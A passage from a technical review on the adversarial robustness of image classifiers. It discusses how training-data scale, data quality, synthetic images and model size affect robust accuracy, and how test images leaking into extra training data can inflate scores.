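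These figures don't separate the effect of the data from the effect of the model. A smaller transformer, ViT-H/14, scored 69.8% with the same data, so the last increase in size added 1.2 points. But both networks are far larger than those that held the earlier records.

Real web images may not be essential for such scores. In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) report 71.54% under AutoAttack on ImageNet with generated images and larger models. They had to add countermeasures because the loss swung up and down during training and the models then overfit to the attacks. But a generator passes on what it learned from its training images. On TinyImageNet, generated images helped much more when the generator had trained on all of ImageNet, so some of the benefit credited to generated images may come from real photographs outside the dataset.

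### More data or better data?

The broadest recent study of training data and robustness measures a different kind of robustness, to visible changes in images. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They altered ImageNet pictures, for example by shifting the colours, overlaying geometric patterns or adding blur, and also used artistic renditions of the same classes. For each model they measured the attack success rate, which is the share of initially correctly classified images that the model gets wrong after the change.

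Taken alone, ten times as much training data went with a success rate 3.2 points lower. But larger models also tend to train on more data. Across these models, the correlation between the two was 0.59. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, they got:

attack success rate (%) = 137.67 − 0.46 · log₁₀(images) − 12.53 · log₁₀(weights)

Ten times as much data lowers the rate by only about half a point when model size is fixed, whereas ten times as many weights lowers it by 12.5 points. Most of the apparent benefit of more data came from the larger models trained on it.

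The quality of the data seems to matter more than the amount. DINOv2-G learned from 142 million carefully selected images and had the lowest attack success rate, 10.3%. SigLIP2-SO400, a model of almost the same size, trained on about 155 times as many web images and did slightly worse. The two models were also trained differently, so selection may not explain the whole difference. Quantity still matters when other factors are similar, since among CLIP models with the same architecture, those trained on more data were almost always more robust.

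These results don't predict accuracy under AutoAttack. The study used no gradient attacks, and networks without adversarial training score about 0% under AutoAttack at 4/255, however much data they were trained on. The study's formula therefore can't be used to estimate how much AdvXL gained from DataComp-1B. The CIFAR-10 experiments with Tiny Images are consistent with the study's finding on data quality, since adding less suitable pictures stopped helping after half a million.

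### Test images in the extra data

Outside data can raise a score unfairly if they include the test images. Tiny Images carries this risk because the CIFAR test sets come from the same collection. Carmon and colleagues left out every picture close to a CIFAR-10 test image, and Gowal and colleagues removed the test images of both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

Test images that leak into the training set would matter more in adversarial training than in ordinary training. A PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 had a robust generalization gap of 41 points by the end of training, so if a tenth of the test images had been in its training set with correct labels, its score could have risen by about 4 points. A network that sees each of a billion pictures only a few times would memorise less, so leaks should raise its score by less. But ImageNet's photographs came from the web, so any web-scale collection may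 contain copies of its test images unless someone has removed them.

Pretraining data can also include the same classes as the target dataset. If it contains thousands of oaks and maples, a good score on CIFAR-100's trees is genuine, but it doesn't show that 500 photographs per class were enough. The same caution applies to CLIP's results on "unseen" classes, since most of them probably appear in its training captions. This overlap is useful to anyone who needs a robust classifier, but it makes the effect of having few examples harder to measure, because the network has trained on more examples of the shared classes than the target dataset contains.
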